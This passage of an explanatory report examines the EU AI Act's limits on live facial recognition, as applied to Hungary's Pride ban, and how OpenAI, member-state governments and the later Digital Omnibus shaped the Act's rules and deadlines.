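None of the exceptions fits. Marchers are not missing people or terrorists, and taking part in a banned march is not one of the 16 listed offences. Hungary punished it with a fine, which is far below the four-year threshold. The police break the Act if they identify marchers live. Prabu and Wisniak are more cautious, writing that Hungary's rules "may be" a direct breach.

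The ban covers only "live" systems, so police could photograph a crowd and run the pictures through a database later. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that a system still counts as live if it works without significant delay, so police cannot escape the ban by adding a short pause. A search several days later would probably not count as live. The Act also forbids untargeted searches of recordings without any link to a crime or a threat, but this rule is one of the high-risk duties and does not apply until December 2027. Until then, opponents would have to rely mainly on data protection law and the Charter.

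Enforcement was also weak. The Act's rules on penalties took effect only on 2 August 2025, after the Budapest Pride march in June, and each country decides how far it can fine its own public bodies. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, where Prabu and Wisniak work, and two other rights groups urged the Commission to open infringement proceedings against Hungary.

According to Prabu and Wisniak, Hungary had not invoked the national-security exclusion as of February 2026. It would have had a weak case for doing so, since the Court of Justice associates national security with threats that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. No statement by Chiusi on the Hungarian rules has been found.

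## How far did companies and governments shape the text?

Chiusi blames big companies and border guards for the direction of the EU's border research, and separately blames governments for the gaps in the AI Act.

In Lea's interview, Chiusi said that "a handful of huge companies" were lobbying, dictating and shaping research on border technology. He also said border guards played a large role. If Frontex, the EU's border agency, or the wider border guard community sees a gap in its capabilities, it can ask the EU to fund a project to fill it. Chiusi wrote in May 2024 that Frontex also evaluates research proposals. He found documents indicating that the border guards of six countries had shaped the proposal for one project, BorderForce, around their own needs. These claims concern influence over EU research, not over the drafting of the Act.

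Chiusi's only known statement about influence on the Act itself is that the member states rejected most of the safeguards for migration, and it does not mention companies. No article by him on lobbying over the Act, on ChatGPT or on the December 2023 deal has turned up, though his Italian journalism may well cover these topics.

### OpenAI and general-purpose models

AI companies had the most at stake in the rules for general-purpose models, which the 2021 proposal did not specifically cover. In *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*, Genna (2024) describes these rules as one of the most contentious issues in the negotiation and says they could have derailed the deal up to the end.

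Before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI began lobbying over whether the AI Act should treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used freedom of information requests to get records from the European Commission. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees told Commission officials they were worried that these systems would count as high-risk by default. In September, the company sent the Commission and the Council a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3, ChatGPT's precursor, was not high-risk "by itself", although customers could put it to high-risk uses. Under that argument, a firm that built software on GPT-3 to sort job applications would carry the high-risk duties instead of OpenAI. Microsoft and Google had also argued for dividing the duties this way.

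OpenAI also made narrower requests. It asked legislators to drop an amendment that would have classified AI as high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work. It wanted to update its systems quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a new assessment. It also asked for exemptions for minor uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions for a teacher to edit.

Parliament's position of June 2023 left out the amendment and did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of EDRi told Perrigo. Daniel Leufer of Access Now thought a new exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions closely matched what OpenAI wanted. The final Act has a similar exemption in Article 6(3), under which suppliers assess their own systems. Parliament's own legal service criticised the "high level of subjectivity left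 to companies", according to a working document that Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) obtained and cited in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, an article for the journalism network Investigate Europe.

However, OpenAI may not have caused these changes. Perrigo's records show the company lobbying the Commission and the Council, but he compares its requests with Parliament's text. The Council's 2022 position did not give OpenAI what it wanted, since it would have applied some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems, with the Commission working out the details later. Legislators also had their own reason to treat these models separately, since such models have no single purpose.

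Parliament wanted developers of foundation models to assess and reduce risks, prevent illegal content and disclose their use of copyrighted training material. These duties would apply to models of any size, including open-source ones. In May 2023, while Parliament was preparing its text, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. He soon withdrew the threat.

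### France, Germany and Italy

In November 2023, a few weeks before the last trilogue, the governments of France, Germany and Italy came out against binding rules for foundation models. Their joint paper proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Developers would publish model cards, which describe what a model can do, its limits and how the developer tested it. The three governments wanted the law to regulate uses of AI rather than the models.

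France and Germany had young companies to protect, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, advised Mistral and owned shares in it. These ties make it hard to separate the companies' influence from the governments', since a government that defends its national champion is both pursuing industrial policy and lobbying on the company's behalf.

Campaigners thought the three governments' position favoured industry. In *Italy sides up with France and Germany against the AI Act*, Don't Spy EU complained of "corporate interference" and called for self-regulation to be stopped at all costs. An Italian open letter from AI scientists, *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi*, also called for rules on large generative models.

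The final Act has two tiers of binding rules. Every developer of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Developers must also document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, but open-source models are mostly exempt from the documentation requirement.

Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication).

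A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token (a word or part of one) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Training it on twice as much text would take about 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. In December 2023, the threshold covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, but none of Mistral's models. The Commission can also add smaller models to this tier, and a developer can argue that a model above the threshold should not be in it.

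The three governments therefore lost on the main point, because the rules are binding and the Commission can fine developers who break them. L'Indipendente's *L'Europa trova un accordo sulle norme per IA e riconoscimento facciale* (2023) judged the deal much more effective than people had expected after the three governments intervened. But the governments did win a narrower duty to assess and reduce a model's risks, which Parliament would have imposed on every developer and the final Act imposes only in the upper tier. Codes of practice also survived as a way for developers to show that they comply with the law.

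Within days of the deal, Key4biz reported that French President Emmanuel Macron was worried the rules could block innovation. A group of countries led by France was still trying to change parts of the text shortly before the ambassadors voted, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions before voting*. The ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024.

### What governments wanted for their police

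The evidence of government influence is stronger on security. Maggiore and colleagues analysed more than 100 documents from meetings of Coreper, the committee of member-state ambassadors that prepares the Council's decisions, and interviewed people who took part in the negotiations. Many of the requests they found match the final Act.

| What governments wanted | Who wanted it | Final Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
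| Exclude national security from the Act | France, later supported by eight other countries | Granted |
| Avoid a wider ban on emotion recognition that would include police | Denmark, the Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia | Granted |
| Exempt prisons and border zones from the ban on live face recognition | Greece | Granted, in recital 19 |
| Avoid a complete ban on crime prediction | Spain, Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland | Granted; the ban covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits |
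| Let police search for extremists by signs of religious or political belief, such as a badge | France | An exception for police whose scope is disputed |
| Allow live face recognition for more offences | France, Italy, Greece and five other countries | Refused; the list has 16 offences |

France's representative told the other ambassadors on 18 November 2022 that the exclusion of security and defence must be "maintained at all costs". The word "maintained" suggests that the exclusion was already in the Council's draft, so the quote does not show that France introduced it. According to Agence Europe, the Council settled the same day on a position with exemptions for the military, defence and national security.

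The idea for the exclusion also predates the fight over the AI Act. Vogiatzoglou traces almost identical wording to 2021, when governments responded to the court rulings on communications data by seeking a similar exclusion in a planned EU law on the privacy of electronic communications. This makes it unlikely that AI companies were behind the exclusion in the AI Act.

Industry's interests came up in the debate about surveillance. Maggiore and colleagues report that on 15 November 2023 the French delegation warned that companies might move to regions "where fundamental rights did not play a role" if the Act did not permit wider use of surveillance technologies. This doesn't show that companies had asked France to make that argument.

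The documents are better evidence of what governments wanted than of why Parliament gave way. One of Parliament's negotiators, speaking anonymously, called the national-security exclusion one of the toughest battles and said, "we lost it". Another participant, also anonymous, recalled that negotiators started discussing the bans at six in the morning, after a night of talks. Spain, which chaired the talks for the Council, wanted to finish before the European elections in June 2024 and before Hungary took over the presidency the following month. Spain also had its own interest in the outcome because its police already used crime prediction software. Its ambassador defended the technology in Coreper in October 2023.

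The article sometimes overstates the governments' victory. It warns that police with national security concerns could now freely use AI surveillance on climate protests, but the Act's national security exclusion covers only systems used exclusively for that purpose. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told the journalists that an exception in the Act does not make something legal, because national constitutions and other laws still protect people. Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel was less reassured, because oversight mostly begins after a violation. Chiusi had made much the same complaint about automated systems in 2020.

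Chiusi blamed the member states eight months before these documents came out, and the documents mostly support him. However, they contain less about migration than about policing, and Parliament also approved the negotiated text.

### Did politicians go too far?

Giuseppe Attardi, an Italian computer scientist, thinks the Act's main problem is political ambition. In *Re: Articolo GDPR could protect us from the AI Act* (Attardi, 2024), a message to the Nexa Center's mailing list, he responded to an article suggesting that big technology companies had steered the law so they could escape it. He agreed with the article that a rights-based law would have been better, but he thought politicians had driven the process because they wanted to "make history" by regulating AI first. In his account, they kept adding complicated mechanisms, such as regulatory sandboxes (supervised environments for testing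 new systems) and the rules for general-purpose models. In his view, Mistral had tried to soften parts of the Act, but mostly out of national self-interest.

Unlike a story about corporate capture, Attardi's account explains why the Act contains rules that many companies disliked. In June 2023, more than 150 executives, including those of Renault and Airbus, warned in an open letter that Parliament's version would harm Europe's competitiveness. Attardi also mentions complaints from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the chief executive of Spotify that the law could block innovation, and notes that some recent AI models were not available in Europe.

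Chiusi is less convincing when he says that politicians added the rules for general-purpose models at the last moment. Both Parliament and the Council had included such rules in their positions months earlier. He also cites no documents to support his claim about politicians' motives. The record fits a narrower version of his argument, in which politicians decided there would be rules and companies influenced who had to follow them.

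### The Digital Omnibus

The pressure on the text continued after the Act became law. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. Its stated aim was to simplify the rules and reduce the burden on businesses, according to Fathallah (2026) in *The EU AI Act and the violent logics of border AI*. Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* reports that by February 2026, governments' comments and amendments on the AI part ran to 226 pages, and describes them as showing a growing desire to regain control over some of the most sensitive points.

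The AI part entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. It postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts. Police and border systems are in the first group, so their duties start 16 months later than planned. The EU's large migration databases have their own, later deadline.

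The Commission justified the delay mainly by arguing that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were not ready. This argument is fair when applied to suppliers, who would otherwise have to guess what counts as adequate testing. It is weaker when applied to a police force, which can assess how its software might harm people without waiting for an engineering standard.

No comment by Chiusi on the Omnibus has turned up, and his August 2025 article on border projects predates the Commission's proposal. In Italy, Padella argued in *AI Act all'italiana* (2026) that the Omnibus had weakened the EU's guarantees and that an Italian text on police use of AI risked making them ineffective through exceptions and weak controls. One of his concerns was the creation of face databases of everyone who takes part in a public event.
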